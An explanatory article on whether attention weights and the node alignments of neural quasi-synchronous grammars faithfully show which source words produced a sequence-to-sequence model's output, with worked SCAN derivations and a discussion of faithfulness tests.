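# Tree-structured node alignments and attention weights as accounts of what produced a sequence-to-sequence model's output

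## What it means to trace an output back to its source

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that turns one string of words or symbols, the source, into another, the target. Researchers first built such models for machine translation. They can also turn plain commands into action sequences for a simple navigation task, or rewrite a sentence in another style. Someone checking or repairing the output often wants to know which part of the source a given part of the target came from.

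Standard models compute numbers called attention weights as they generate output, and people commonly take the source words with the largest weights as the origin of an output word. A much smaller family of models uses a grammar to generate the target as a tree, and links each node of that tree to a node in a tree over the source. These links are called node alignments. Whether attention weights or node alignments correctly identify where an output came from depends on which meaning of "came from" one has in mind.

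### From one string to another

Write $x$ for the source and $y$ for the target. The model defines $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each possible target given the source, and to translate is to search for a target with a high probability. Nobody can list all the possible targets, so the usual model breaks the probability up word by word:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the target word at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the target prefix, the words already written. The factoring is exact because the chain rule of probability applies to any distribution over strings. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) describes the two connected networks that compute these probabilities. The encoder gives each source word a contextual encoding, a vector that depends on both the word and the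 rest of the sentence. The decoder uses those vectors and the target prefix to compute a probability for every possible next word.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The decoder writes "Le", then uses the English sentence and "Le" to write "chien", and so on. When it reaches "noir", it can draw on the four English words and the three French words it has already written.

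*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention into machine translation. At each step, attention gives the decoder a weighted mixture of the encoder's vectors instead of one fixed summary of the sentence. Each source word's weight, between 0 and 1, sets how much of its vector goes into the mixture.

A parse tree divides a sentence into phrases, and those into smaller phrases, down to single words. Each node covers a span, which is a run of consecutive words. In the English example, one node might cover "the dog", another "is black", and the root all four words.

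### Provenance: meaning, use and steps

Kim (2021) wrote in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Latent Neural Grammars* that node alignments supply "provenance and a causal mechanism" for each part of the output. Provenance generally means the history of how something came to be. W3C, the web standards body, defines it in *PROV-Overview* (2013) as information about who and what was involved in producing a piece of data, which can be used to judge the data's quality or trustworthiness. For a sequence-to-sequence model, the provenance of a target word or span is a record of which parts of the source it came from and by what steps.

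Database researchers distinguish finer kinds of provenance. *Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations* (2024) separates where-provenance (the place in the input a value came from), why-provenance (input records that explain why a result is in the answer) and how-provenance (a detailed account of how the query produced the result). *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) notes that, under many definitions, two queries that always return the same answer can still differ in the provenance of that answer. Under those definitions, provenance depends on the computation and one cannot recover it from the inputs and outputs alone, which also applies to neural networks.

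Translation needs a slightly different split, because a translator rarely copies words from the source. "Noir", for example, does not appear in the English sentence. Anyone who knows both languages can identify "black" as the source word with the same meaning, without having seen the model.

Tracing an output can also mean finding which words the model used to produce it. French adjectives agree with their nouns, so "noir" is masculine because "chien" is; after a feminine noun it would be "noire". A model that worked out the gender from the sentence, rather than defaulting to the masculine, therefore used "dog" or "chien" as well as "black". Bahdanau and colleagues made a similar observation about "the man", which their model translated as "l'homme". Choosing between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" as the translation of "the" requires looking at the noun that follows.

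A list of the source words behind an output word doesn't show how the model used them. The decoder might get the gender of "noir" from the encoder's vector for "black", into which the encoder has mixed information about "dog", or from "chien" in the target prefix. "Dog" belongs on the list for "noir" in both cases, so the list can't be used to distinguish them.

A model computes every target word from something, but some target words have no counterpart in the meaning of the source sentence. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Chinese sentence about crowded airfields and delayed flights. Its English version contains the words "as a result of", which human annotators linked to nothing in the Chinese. Unlinked words made up between 4.7% and 9.2% of the target words in the paper's three test sets.

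Nguyen measured how much the choice of attribution question matters, using a language model called OLMoE and 120 short factual questions. The method was Integrated Gradients, which scores each input word by adding up the output's sensitivity to it as the input goes from blank to its real value. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total score, and the user's question 25%. When Nguyen held the earlier words fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five top-ranked prompt words changed. The percentages may not carry over to long translations, because the measurement covers one scoring method and answers of at most 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the same confusion about what the scores mean would arise there. If someone investigates an invented fact in a summary and finds most of the score on the summary's own earlier words, the scores show only which of the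 available words helped to predict the next one. The source document may still have contributed to the invented fact.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities of an explanation that researchers had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation but would convince nobody. Asking people which words they would rely on, and presenting their answer as the model's reasoning, would give a perfectly plausible explanation with no connection to the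 model.

The link from "noir" to "black" is plausible in this way, since we would accept it from any method, including a bilingual dictionary. An odd-looking link is no easier to judge. If a method traces "noir" to "the", either the model relied on "the" or the method misreported it, and we cannot tell which from the oddness alone. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also rule out tests that depend on the correct answer, since a model's mistakes have causes too.

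A translation model can encode information about a sentence's syntax without using it to translate, as Lyu and colleagues point out. If a researcher can recover a parse tree from the model's vectors, the vectors contain syntactic information, but the model's output may not depend on it.

The field still lacks an agreed formal definition of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score input features, notes that researchers measure it in several non-equivalent ways. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. They reason that an explanation simplifies the model, so it will always depart from what the model does on some input, and every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They would instead ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs.

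### What the tests can show

In translation, an explanation can be checked against links that bilingual annotators have already drawn by hand between the words of sentence pairs. The alignment error rate measures how far the explanation's links disagree with theirs (lower is better). This tests plausibility, since it shows whether the explanation matches words with the same meaning, but it has to skip words that the annotators left unlinked.

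Ablation comes closer to the model: remove some of the input and see what happens to the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, proposed two scores for it. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to its own prediction $j$ on the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation picks out. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

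Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction's probability when we remove the words an explanation chose, and it should be large if the explanation is faithful. Sufficiency is the fall when we keep only those words, and it should be small. DeYoung and colleagues defined both measures for classifiers, but we can apply them to a sequence-to-sequence model by treating the next target word as the prediction. Suppose an explanation chooses "black" as the source of "noir", and the model gives "noir" a probability of 0.9 with the full source sentence, 0.2 without "black", and 0.6 with "black" as the only source word. Comprehensiveness is then 0.7 and sufficiency is 0.3.

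A large drop is decent evidence that the removed word mattered, but it is weaker than it looks, because a sentence with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment on image classifiers in which researchers deleted 90% of the input features from the training and test images and retrained. The classifiers still reached decent accuracy, so part of the damage that earlier ablations found probably came from the images being unfamiliar. Retraining removes that problem, but it tests a different model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead blank out words throughout the original training, so that missing words are already familiar to the model. This is a good fix, but it requires control over the training.

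A small drop in score is harder to interpret than a large one. Ablation scores treat each part of the input as contributing independently, but in translation the parts overlap. If the experimenter blanks out "dog", the decoder can still take the gender of "noir" from "chien", so a small drop does not show that "dog" played no part in the original run. The experimenter therefore has to choose what to hold fixed to fit the question. Nguyen's rule is to disturb only the words the question is about, and to rescore the original output instead of letting the model write a new one.

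Another way to test an explanation is to measure how well it helps an outsider predict the model's output. Li and colleagues used each of four methods to pick the most relevant source word and the most relevant word of the target prefix. They then trained a separate network, a proxy, to predict from those words alone what the translation model would write next. They scored the predictions by perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. On German–English translation, the proxy reached 5.5 with words picked by the best method, while the translation model itself scored 54.3 when given the same words with everything else masked. Because the words were the same, this tenfold gap shows how misleading plain ablation can be in translation. Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the mismatch between full sentences in training and fragments in testing.

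The same study shows that methods can rank differently on plausibility and predictive value. On a large Chinese–English task, attention weights agreed with human alignments better (error rate 42.1) than gradient norms (49.3), which measure how much the output changes when a word's vector changes slightly. Gradient norms did better on the proxy test, with a perplexity of 16.5 compared with 27.3 for attention. The two rankings agreed on two other test sets.

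But a proxy is a second model, so its success shows only that the chosen words carry enough information to predict the output, not that the first model used them. An explanation can also leak the answer, and Lyu and colleagues warn that when the outsider is a network, the leak can take forms that no person would notice. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They give a student network maps of word importance that they computed using the finished translation, and they use the student's scores only to compare methods.

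The most direct way to test whether a link or weight inside the model produced "noir" is to alter it, leave the rest alone, and run the remaining computation again. Madsen and colleagues require that the explanation predict the size of the change, within a set tolerance, before anyone runs the altered model. They also require that the alteration be of a kind that training prepared the model for. A match shows that the link or weight has the claimed effect, at least for alterations of that kind.

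If changing a quantity leaves the output the same, the model may not have used that quantity, or it may have got the same information by another route. Some researchers treat two settings that yield the same output as proof that the explanation explained nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this inference to an assumption, which they do not necessarily endorse, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject that assumption because many sorting algorithms return the same sorted list using different steps. The equivalent database queries are another counterexample.

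Occasionally researchers can construct data so that they know in advance what a model must rely on. One way, described in Lyu and colleagues' survey, is to shuffle the labels of a set of reviews, then change every article to "the" in the reviews now labelled positive and to "a" in the others. A model that beats chance on such data must be using the articles, so an explanation method that fails to identify them is unfaithful. A method that does identify them may still be unfaithful on ordinary text, which is far messier.

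### Explanations built into the model and explanations read off afterwards

A built-in explanation is part of how the model produces its output, while a post-hoc explanation comes from applying a method to a finished model. Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods assume the model has properties that ordinary training doesn't require, such as responding meaningfully when a word is missing. One of their conditions for an interpretable model is that the quantities in the explanation be part of the computation that produces the output. Even when a model meets their conditions, they promise correct answers only to specified questions, not an understanding of the whole network.

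Researchers disagree about how much testing a built-in explanation needs. DeYoung and colleagues describe models as faithful by construction when one module picks out some words and another makes the prediction from those words alone. They run no faithfulness tests on these models, noting that this assumes the two modules are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg are stricter. They treat inherent interpretability as only a claim until somebody has checked it, and researchers once made the same claim for attention. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a structural guarantee covers only what the structure rules out. In the two-module case, we know without an experiment that a word the first module discarded cannot have reached the second. The guarantee does not explain why the first module kept the words it did.

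Attention weights and node alignments are both hard to place in this division. Each is a working part of its model, but Lyu and colleagues class the analysis of attention as post-hoc because a person later interprets a large weight to mean that a word was important. A similar argument could apply to a node alignment, since it joins two nodes in the computation and a person then interprets it as joining two stretches of text.

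The question for both node alignments and attention weights is under what conditions they correctly identify the source words a model used for a given part of the output, and the steps by which the model used them. No study seems to have applied the same faithfulness test to both, so the comparison has to rest on what each model's structure rules out and on experiments that examined one or the other.

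## How a quasi-synchronous grammar generates text and aligns each span

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols or words. Generation starts from one symbol and applies rules until only words are left. The replacements form a tree with those words at the bottom. The grammar is context-free because the choice of rule for a symbol depends only on that symbol, not on its neighbors. In a quasi-synchronous context-free grammar, the words belong to the target language, and each symbol is paired with a node in the source sentence's tree. These pairings are the node alignments.

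### From synchronous to quasi-synchronous grammar

In *Quasi-Synchronous Grammars*, Smith and Eisner (2006) proposed the formalism as a looser alternative to synchronous grammar. A synchronous grammar builds the source and target trees together, expanding a node in one tree and its partner in the other at each step. In the basic context-free version, the trees must match node for node, although a node's children may be reordered.

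Real translations often don't match this well. Smith and Eisner cite Hwa and colleagues, who found in 2002 that human translations from Chinese into English preserved only 39–42% of the Chinese dependencies, the links between words and the words they modify. More elaborate heuristics for matching the two sides raised the figure to 67%.

Some mismatches between trees come from different annotation conventions. *Phrase Dependency Machine Translation with Quasi-Synchronous Tree-to-Tree Features* (Gimpel and Smith, 2014) gives the example of "in the us" and its German counterpart "in den usa". The English parser attaches "the" to "us", while the German parser attaches both "den" and "usa" to "in". Other mismatches come from real differences between the languages. In "wir wollen keinen" ("we do not want one"), the single word "keinen" covers both "not" and "one", which stand on either side of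 "want". Synchronous context-free grammars cannot handle this pair. A more powerful kind of synchronous grammar can, but it needs far more computation.

A translator already has the source sentence, so Smith and Eisner take its tree as given and build from it a grammar that generates only target sentences. They call the part of the source that a target symbol links to its "sense". The English word "bank" has one sense when linked to the French "banque" and another when linked to "rive", a river bank. If the French sentence contains "banque nationale", the grammar can give a high probability to an English noun with the sense "banque" taking an adjective with the sense "nationale". The source tree influences the target tree through such probabilities but does not determine its shape.

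Synchronous grammar is a special case of this scheme with two extra requirements. The children of a target node must link to different source nodes, and those source nodes must be children of the source node that the target parent links to. Smith and Eisner also let a target node link to nothing and exempt these empty links from both requirements.

To test whether the extra freedom helps, they trained grammars on up to 100,000 German–English sentence pairs, using trees in which every node is a word. The strictest grammar required a parent and child in the target to link to a parent and child in the source, or to nothing. With the full training set, its cross-entropy was 13.44 (lower values mean the model gives the real translations of unseen sentences a higher probability). Allowing any arrangement reduced the cross-entropy to 11.27 and the alignment error rate from 33.6% to 26.0%.

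A grammar can get better at predicting translations while its links agree less with those that people draw. When Smith and Eisner relaxed the strict grammar a little, letting the source parent and child swap roles or be the same word, cross-entropy improved to 12.38 but the error rate rose slightly, to 34.4%.

Researchers later used quasi-synchronous grammars for question answering, recognising paraphrases, simplifying sentences and transferring a parser from one language to another, among other uses that Gimpel and Smith list. These systems mostly took the source tree from an existing parser and scored rules with hand-designed features. Kim replaced the features with a neural network and made both trees latent, so the model infers them during training.

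### Three types of rule

For a source tree $s$, Kim's grammar has rules of three types:

$$S \to A[\alpha]$$

$$A[\alpha] \to B[\beta]\,C[\gamma]$$

$$D[\alpha] \to w$$

$S$ is the start symbol, which every derivation uses once. $A$ is a nonterminal, a symbol that always splits into two symbols. $D$ is a preterminal, which becomes a single target word $w$. $B$ and $C$ can each be a nonterminal or a preterminal. The Greek letters stand for nodes of the source tree, so $A[\alpha]$ is the target symbol $A$ aligned to source node $\alpha$.

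The nonterminals are only numbered labels, such as $N_0$ and $N_1$. No one assigns them roles in advance, such as standing for noun phrases, so any role a label has comes from training. In the experiments on the SCAN navigation commands, Kim used ten nonterminals and one preterminal.

Under these rules, the grammar cannot generate a one-word target, because $S$ must become a nonterminal and every nonterminal must split. This was a problem in a SCAN test where the training data contain "jump" only as a command by itself, with the output JUMP. Kim worked around this by doubling both sides of the training example, to "jump jump" and JUMP JUMP.

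In the general definition, $\alpha$ can be any set of source nodes. A binary tree over $n$ words has $2n-1$ nodes, so a four-word command has 7 nodes and 128 possible sets. A sentence of 20 words has 39 nodes and about 550 billion sets, and a splitting rule needs three of them. Smith and Eisner therefore allowed at most one node per symbol. Kim follows them but requires exactly one.

A target node can link to at most one source node, though several target nodes can link to the same one. In the French example from the previous section, "noir" takes its meaning from "black" and its gender from "dog". A single link can point to "black", or to a node that covers both words and everything between them, but it cannot select only those two words. Smith and Eisner suggested allowing links to sets of two or three nodes in a fixed relation, such as child, parent and grandparent. This would keep the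 number of options small, but it would help here only if the two words were related in that way.

Requiring exactly one node also rules out empty links, so Kim's grammar has to attach every target word to some part of the source, even words like "as a result of" that human annotators left unlinked. A link to a source word therefore doesn't imply that the target word translates it.

### Scoring the rules

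A source node belongs to one sentence, so a rule that mentions it may never have occurred before. Counting how often each rule appears in the training data would be useless. Smith and Eisner's answer was to let a rule's probability depend on a node only through properties that recur across sentences, such as its grammatical label or its most important word. Kim represents the node by a vector instead. The vector for a target symbol and its source node is a sum:

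$$\mathbf{e}_{A[\alpha]} = \mathbf{u}_A + \mathbf{h}_\alpha$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_A$ is a learned vector for the symbol $A$, the same in every sentence, and $\mathbf{h}_\alpha$ is a vector for the source node.

A network called a TreeLSTM computes the node vectors from the bottom of the source tree upwards. Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, designed it by adapting the LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word and carries a memory along. In their version for binary trees, only the leaves receive word vectors. A node with a left child $l$ and a right child $r$ gets a memory $\mathbf{c}_\alpha$ and a vector $\mathbf{h}_\alpha$ from its children:

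$$\mathbf{c}_\alpha = \mathbf{i} \odot \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{f}_l \odot \mathbf{c}_l + \mathbf{f}_r \odot \mathbf{c}_r, \qquad \mathbf{h}_\alpha = \mathbf{o} \odot \tanh(\mathbf{c}_\alpha)$$

The network computes everything on the right from the children's vectors and memories. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ holds new content, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. $\mathbf{i}$, $\mathbf{o}$, $\mathbf{f}_l$ and $\mathbf{f}_r$ are gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of each quantity passes through. Because each child has its own gate, the network can keep one child's memory and discard most of the other's. Tai and colleagues give the example of a node over a noun phrase and a verb phrase, where emphasising the verb phrase might help.

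The vector for "jump twice" depends only on those two words, though not necessarily equally. For some experiments, Kim first ran an ordinary LSTM over the whole sentence in both directions. In those experiments, every node vector depends on every source word, which strongly affects whether the alignments are faithful.

The probability of a splitting rule is a softmax over the permitted pairs of children:

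$$p(A[\alpha] \to B[\beta]\,C[\gamma]) = \frac{\exp\big(f_1(\mathbf{e}_{A[\alpha]})^\top (f_2(\mathbf{e}_{B[\beta]}) + f_3(\mathbf{e}_{C[\gamma]}))\big)}{\sum_{B'[\beta'],\,C'[\gamma']} \exp\big(f_1(\mathbf{e}_{A[\alpha]})^\top (f_2(\mathbf{e}_{B'[\beta']}) + f_3(\mathbf{e}_{C'[\gamma']}))\big)}$$

The small neural networks $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ transform the vectors for the parent, left child and right child respectively. The numerator is large when the transformed parent vector points in a similar direction to the sum of the transformed child vectors. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every permitted pair, so the probabilities sum to 1. Forbidden pairs get a probability of zero.

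The other two types of rule work in the same way. To score $D[\alpha] \to w$, the model compares a transformed vector for $D[\alpha]$ with a learned vector for $w$ and adds a constant for that word. It then applies a softmax over the target vocabulary. For $S \to A[\alpha]$, the softmax runs over the permitted choices of $A$ and $\alpha$.

In the splitting formula, the left and right children contribute separate terms to the sum inside the exponential, so the probability is a product of one factor for each child. Given the parent, the model therefore chooses the two children independently unless a restriction ties them together. For a command such as "x after y", if both "x" and "y" are likely in each position, the model can pick "x" for both. Kim saw the grammar turn such commands into two copies of "x" or two copies of "y", and the independent choices may be part of the reason. A grammar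 with several nonterminals can avoid the problem by using a different parent label for each order.

### A worked derivation

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands with 13 input words and 6 possible actions. Fixed definitions determine the one correct output for each command. "x twice" means the actions for x, repeated, and "x after y" means the actions for y followed by those for x, so the correct output for "jump twice after walk" is WALK JUMP JUMP.

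Suppose the source tree divides the command into "jump twice" and "after walk", and each of those into its two words. It has seven nodes: the root, the two phrases and the four words. I will write each node as the words it covers, and the single preterminal as $P$. One derivation of the correct output uses these rules, with invented probabilities on the right:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S &\to N_0[\text{root}] & 1 \\
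N_0[\text{root}] &\to P[\text{walk}]\; N_1[\text{jump twice}] & 0.9 \\
N_1[\text{jump twice}] &\to P[\text{jump}]\; P[\text{jump}] & 0.8 \\
P[\text{walk}] &\to \text{WALK} & 0.95 \\
P[\text{jump}] &\to \text{JUMP} \quad \text{(used twice)} & 0.95
\end{aligned}
$$

The probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of its rules, with a rule counted each time it is used:

$$1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.617$$

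Each target node covers a span of the output and links to one source node, so we can read off a source span for every target span:

| Target span | Symbol | Source span |
|---|---|---|
| WALK JUMP JUMP | $N_0$ | jump twice after walk |
| WALK | $P$ | walk |
| JUMP JUMP | $N_1$ | jump twice |
| JUMP (first) | $P$ | jump |
| JUMP (second) | $P$ | jump |

A synchronous context-free grammar could not produce this derivation, because both JUMPs link to the same source node and "walk" is a grandchild of the root rather than a child.

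The words "twice" and "after" have no rows of their own. "Twice" appears only as part of "jump twice", whose vector the model used when it chose to produce two copies of "jump". "After" appears only in the first row. If the command were "jump twice and walk", WALK would still link to "walk" and JUMP JUMP to "jump twice", but the output would be JUMP JUMP WALK. "After" affects the order of the phrases, and the only record of this is the rule that split the root, so someone who looked up the links for individual words would miss it.

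The table describes one derivation, but the same output can have others. Suppose the root splits into $N_2[\text{root}]$ and $P[\text{jump}]$, and $N_2[\text{root}]$ then splits into $P[\text{walk}]$ and $P[\text{jump}]$. The output is still WALK JUMP JUMP, and its three words have the same links. But WALK JUMP is now a unit, linked to the entire command, and JUMP JUMP no longer is. The probability of an output string is the sum of the probabilities of all its derivations, while a set of node alignments belongs to only one derivation.

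Even the most sensible derivation can link a phrase to a source span that looks too large. In the derivation Kim prints for "run left twice after jump right twice", the first half of the output links to "after jump right twice". The rules would also have allowed a link to just "jump right twice".

Repeating an action three times leads to a stranger link, because every splitting rule has exactly two children. Kim's trained model handled "look right thrice" with these two rules:

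$$N_1[\text{look right thrice}] \to N_8[\text{look right thrice}]\; N_4[\text{look right}]$$

$$N_8[\text{look right thrice}] \to N_4[\text{look right}]\; N_4[\text{look right}]$$

The first two repetitions form a unit under $N_8$, and that unit links to "look right thrice". In this model, $N_8$ marks the part that remains after one repetition has split off. Without that label, the link would suggest that the model had translated "thrice" as two repetitions. Interpreting a node alignment therefore requires the symbol and the rule as well as the source span.

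A related grammar treats the same words more openly. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, also use the name quasi-synchronous, but each of their rules pairs a source pattern with a target pattern. On SCAN, their method found these rules (among others):

$$NT \to \langle NT_1 \text{ after } NT_2,\; NT_2\; NT_1 \rangle$$

$$NT \to \langle NT_1 \text{ thrice},\; NT_1\; NT_1\; NT_1 \rangle$$

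$NT$ is the only nonterminal, and the subscripts show which parts correspond. Repeating $NT_1$ on the target side goes beyond an ordinary synchronous grammar. A rule here includes the word that caused the reversal or the repetition, whereas in Kim's grammar that word is somewhere inside the span of the parent's node. The drawback is that the list of rules is fixed and produces no output for some inputs. Kim's grammar has no such list, since the network can score any combination of symbols and nodes that the restrictions permit.

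### Restrictions on the links

For a four-word command, Kim's SCAN grammar would have 415,030 possible splitting rules if any symbol could pair with any node, but Kim restricts the pairings. In the SCAN and style-transfer experiments, the start symbol can lead only to the root of the source tree. Nonterminals pair only with nodes that cover at least two words, and preterminals only with single words. In a splitting rule, each child must link to the same source node as its parent or to a descendant of that node. These restrictions leave 14,440 splitting rules for the source tree in the worked example.

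These restrictions determine much of what the alignments look like. Each node in the target tree can link only to all or part of its parent's source span. If the parent of JUMP JUMP links to "jump twice", the links for JUMP JUMP must fall within that phrase. Every target word links to a single source word, even if it expresses a whole phrase. Tidy alignments are partly the result of these rules, so they aren't by themselves a sign that the model has learned anything about the language.

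Kim found the restrictions crucial for the SCAN tests that require new combinations of familiar words. Lou and Tu (2023) provide some further evidence in *Improving Grammar-based Sequence-to-Sequence Modeling with Decomposition and Constraints*. They built two faster variants of the grammar, one of which separates the source nodes in a rule in a way that prevents it from enforcing the descendant restriction. This variant reached 9% accuracy on SCAN's random split, while the one with the restriction reached 95%. Lou and Tu attribute the gap to the missing restriction, but the variants also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap the restriction explains.

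For translation, Kim restricted splits more tightly by requiring the two target children to link to two different direct children of the parent's source node. If that node is a single word with no children, both target children link to that same word. Kim also let any symbol combine with any source node, so a single target word can link to a phrase.

This tighter restriction rules out the worked derivation. "Jump twice" has to split into one part linked to "jump" and another linked to "twice", so with the same source tree the second JUMP would have to come from "twice". With only one preterminal and no LSTM run over the sentence beforehand, the model could not determine from "twice" whether to write JUMP or RUN. With more preterminals, the label could carry the choice of verb, but the alignment would still point to the wrong word.

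French negation shows the effect on real output. Kim's model translated "he is not daxy", where "daxy" is an invented adjective, as "il n est pas daxiste". A French speaker would link both "n" and "pas" to "not". The tighter restriction rules out this alignment because it requires all target words that come from one source word to be adjacent, and "est" stands between these two. The translation is correct, but the model linked "n" to "is" and only "pas" to "not".

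Lou and Tu consider the descendant restriction too loose and the direct-child restriction too tight. Their compromise penalises distant links without forbidding them. For a splitting rule $r$, let $d(r)$ be the number of steps down the source tree from the parent's node to the child's node, taking the larger number if the two children differ. During training, each rule earns a reward of

$$\zeta(d(r)) = d(r)\,e^{-d(r)},$$

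which is about 0.37 for one step, 0.27 for two and 0.15 for three. In the worked derivation, the rule that splits the root has a distance of two because of "walk", and the rule for "jump twice" has a distance of one.

In Lou and Tu's version of Kim's grammar, the softer rule, the reward, raised scores the most. When the task was rewriting sentences to emphasise an adjective, BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference text, was 28.8 with neither restriction on splits, 31.5 with the descendant restriction and 36.8 with the reward. On English–French translation, BLEU was 28.6 with neither, 29.1 with the direct-child restriction and 30.5 with the reward. But in the faster variant that can enforce restrictions, the descendant restriction lowered the score on all three style-transfer tasks. Whether a hard restriction helps seems to depend on the rest of the model and on the task.

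Lou and Tu also noticed that Kim's grammar often linked some source nodes to several target nodes and others to none. They added a training penalty for linking more than a set number of target nodes to any one source node. The number of target nodes is fixed for a given output, so this penalty pushes links towards source nodes that have few or none. They did not require a minimum number of links for each source node, because some nodes of a binary tree are meaningless. For example, any binary tree for "Harry James Potter" must contain either "Harry James" or "James Potter".

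The cap raised the BLEU score of Lou and Tu's version of Kim's grammar from 28.6 to 31.9, but it's less clear that it makes the alignments more accurate. BLEU compares the output with a reference, so it doesn't measure whether the redistributed links are better. In the worked derivation, two target nodes link to "jump", while "twice", "after" and "after walk" have no links. This alignment is correct but very uneven, and a cap of one would make the model less likely to produce it.

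### Copying whole phrases

When the source and target are in the same language, much of the text may stay the same. Kim adds a special nonterminal for this, which reproduces all the words under its source node:

$$p(A_{\text{COPY}}[\alpha] \to v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is the text that } \alpha \text{ covers} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A similar preterminal copies single words. The copy symbol and the chosen node together determine the text. A copied phrase has one link for all its words, and the target span is identical to the source span. This is close to what database researchers call where-provenance.

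Kim shows the mechanism at work on a sentence that the model had to turn into the passive, "unifirst corp. declared a 2-for-1 stock split". The output was "a 2-for-1 stock split is declared by unifirst corp." These are some of its alignments:

| Target span | Source span | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| unifirst corp. | unifirst corp. | yes |
| stock split | stock split | yes |
| declared | declared | yes |
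| is | declared | no |
| by | unifirst | no |
| a 2-for-1 | unifirst corp. declared a 2-for-1 | no (but "2-for-1" is) |

"Is" and "by" have no counterparts in the active sentence, but the grammar had to link them to something. The choices are reasonable, since "is" goes with the verb and "by" introduces the company, but neither link is a translation. The last row comes from a bad source tree, which groups "a 2-for-1" with the words before it instead of with "stock split". Ideally the model would have copied "a 2-for-1 stock split" in one piece, as Kim notes, but no node of the tree covers exactly those words. A copy link shows exactly where the text came from, but it can only pick out phrases that the source tree contains.

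Kim also considered symbols that use an ordinary language model to generate text. One would produce a target word with no source node attached, which would bring back the empty link. Another would translate a whole source phrase at once, which would suit idioms such as "kicked the bucket" that can't be understood word by word. In early trials the combined model soon used the language model to generate everything, so Kim dropped the idea.

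Wang, Titov and colleagues, including Kim, made a version of it work in a later paper, *Hierarchical Phrase-based Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2022). Their grammar divides the source into phrases and reorders them, and a sequence-to-sequence network then translates each one. The alignments link phrases but not the words inside them. How much they reveal depends on the number of phrases, which the model draws from a distribution that favours small numbers. With a single phrase, the grammar reduces to an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model, and the only link joins the whole output to the whole source.

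## How the trees are learned, and how accurate and fast the grammar is

The SCAN data contain only pairs of strings, such as "jump twice after walk" and WALK JUMP JUMP, so Kim's model has to learn the trees, links and rule probabilities from these pairs. It adds up the probabilities of all possible target trees, but takes source trees one at a time from a separate parser, which is trained alongside the grammar.

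### Summing over the target trees

Suppose first that we already have the source tree $s$. The probability of the target string is then a sum over every target tree $t$ that has those words at the bottom:

$$p(y \mid s) = \sum_{t} p(t \mid s)$$

A sentence of ordinary length has too many of these trees to list. Twenty words have about 1.8 billion binary trees, before counting the possible symbols and links for each node. The inside algorithm, a standard method for context-free grammars, computes the exact sum without listing the trees. It computes a total for each short span once and reuses it in the longer spans that contain it.

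Write $I(i,k,A[\alpha])$ for the total probability that the symbol $A[\alpha]$ generates target words $i$ to $k$. For a single word, this is the probability of the rule that writes the word. For a longer span,

$$I(i,k,A[\alpha]) = \sum_{j=i}^{k-1} \sum_{B[\beta],\,C[\gamma]} p(A[\alpha] \to B[\beta]\,C[\gamma])\; I(i,j,B[\beta])\; I(j{+}1,k,C[\gamma])$$

The algorithm tries every place to split the span in two and every rule that could have split the parent there. For each combination, it multiplies the rule's probability by the totals it has already computed for the two halves.

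In the worked example, the main derivation of WALK JUMP JUMP had a probability of 0.617. The second derivation, in which WALK JUMP forms a unit, uses two other splitting rules. Say that $N_0[\text{root}] \to N_2[\text{root}]\,P[\text{jump}]$ has a probability of 0.05 and $N_2[\text{root}] \to P[\text{walk}]\,P[\text{jump}]$ has 0.4. The algorithm first fills in the two-word spans. $N_1[\text{jump twice}]$ generates JUMP JUMP with probability $0.8 \times 0.95^2 = 0.722$, and $N_2[\text{root}]$ generates WALK JUMP with probability $0.4 \times 0.95^2 = 0.361$. The total for the whole string is then

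$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.722 \;+\; 0.05 \times 0.361 \times 0.95 \;\approx\; 0.617 + 0.017 \;=\; 0.634$$

This reuse is valid only because the grammar is context-free. $N_1[\text{jump twice}]$ generates its output independently of the surrounding target words, so one number is enough for each combination of span, symbol and source node.

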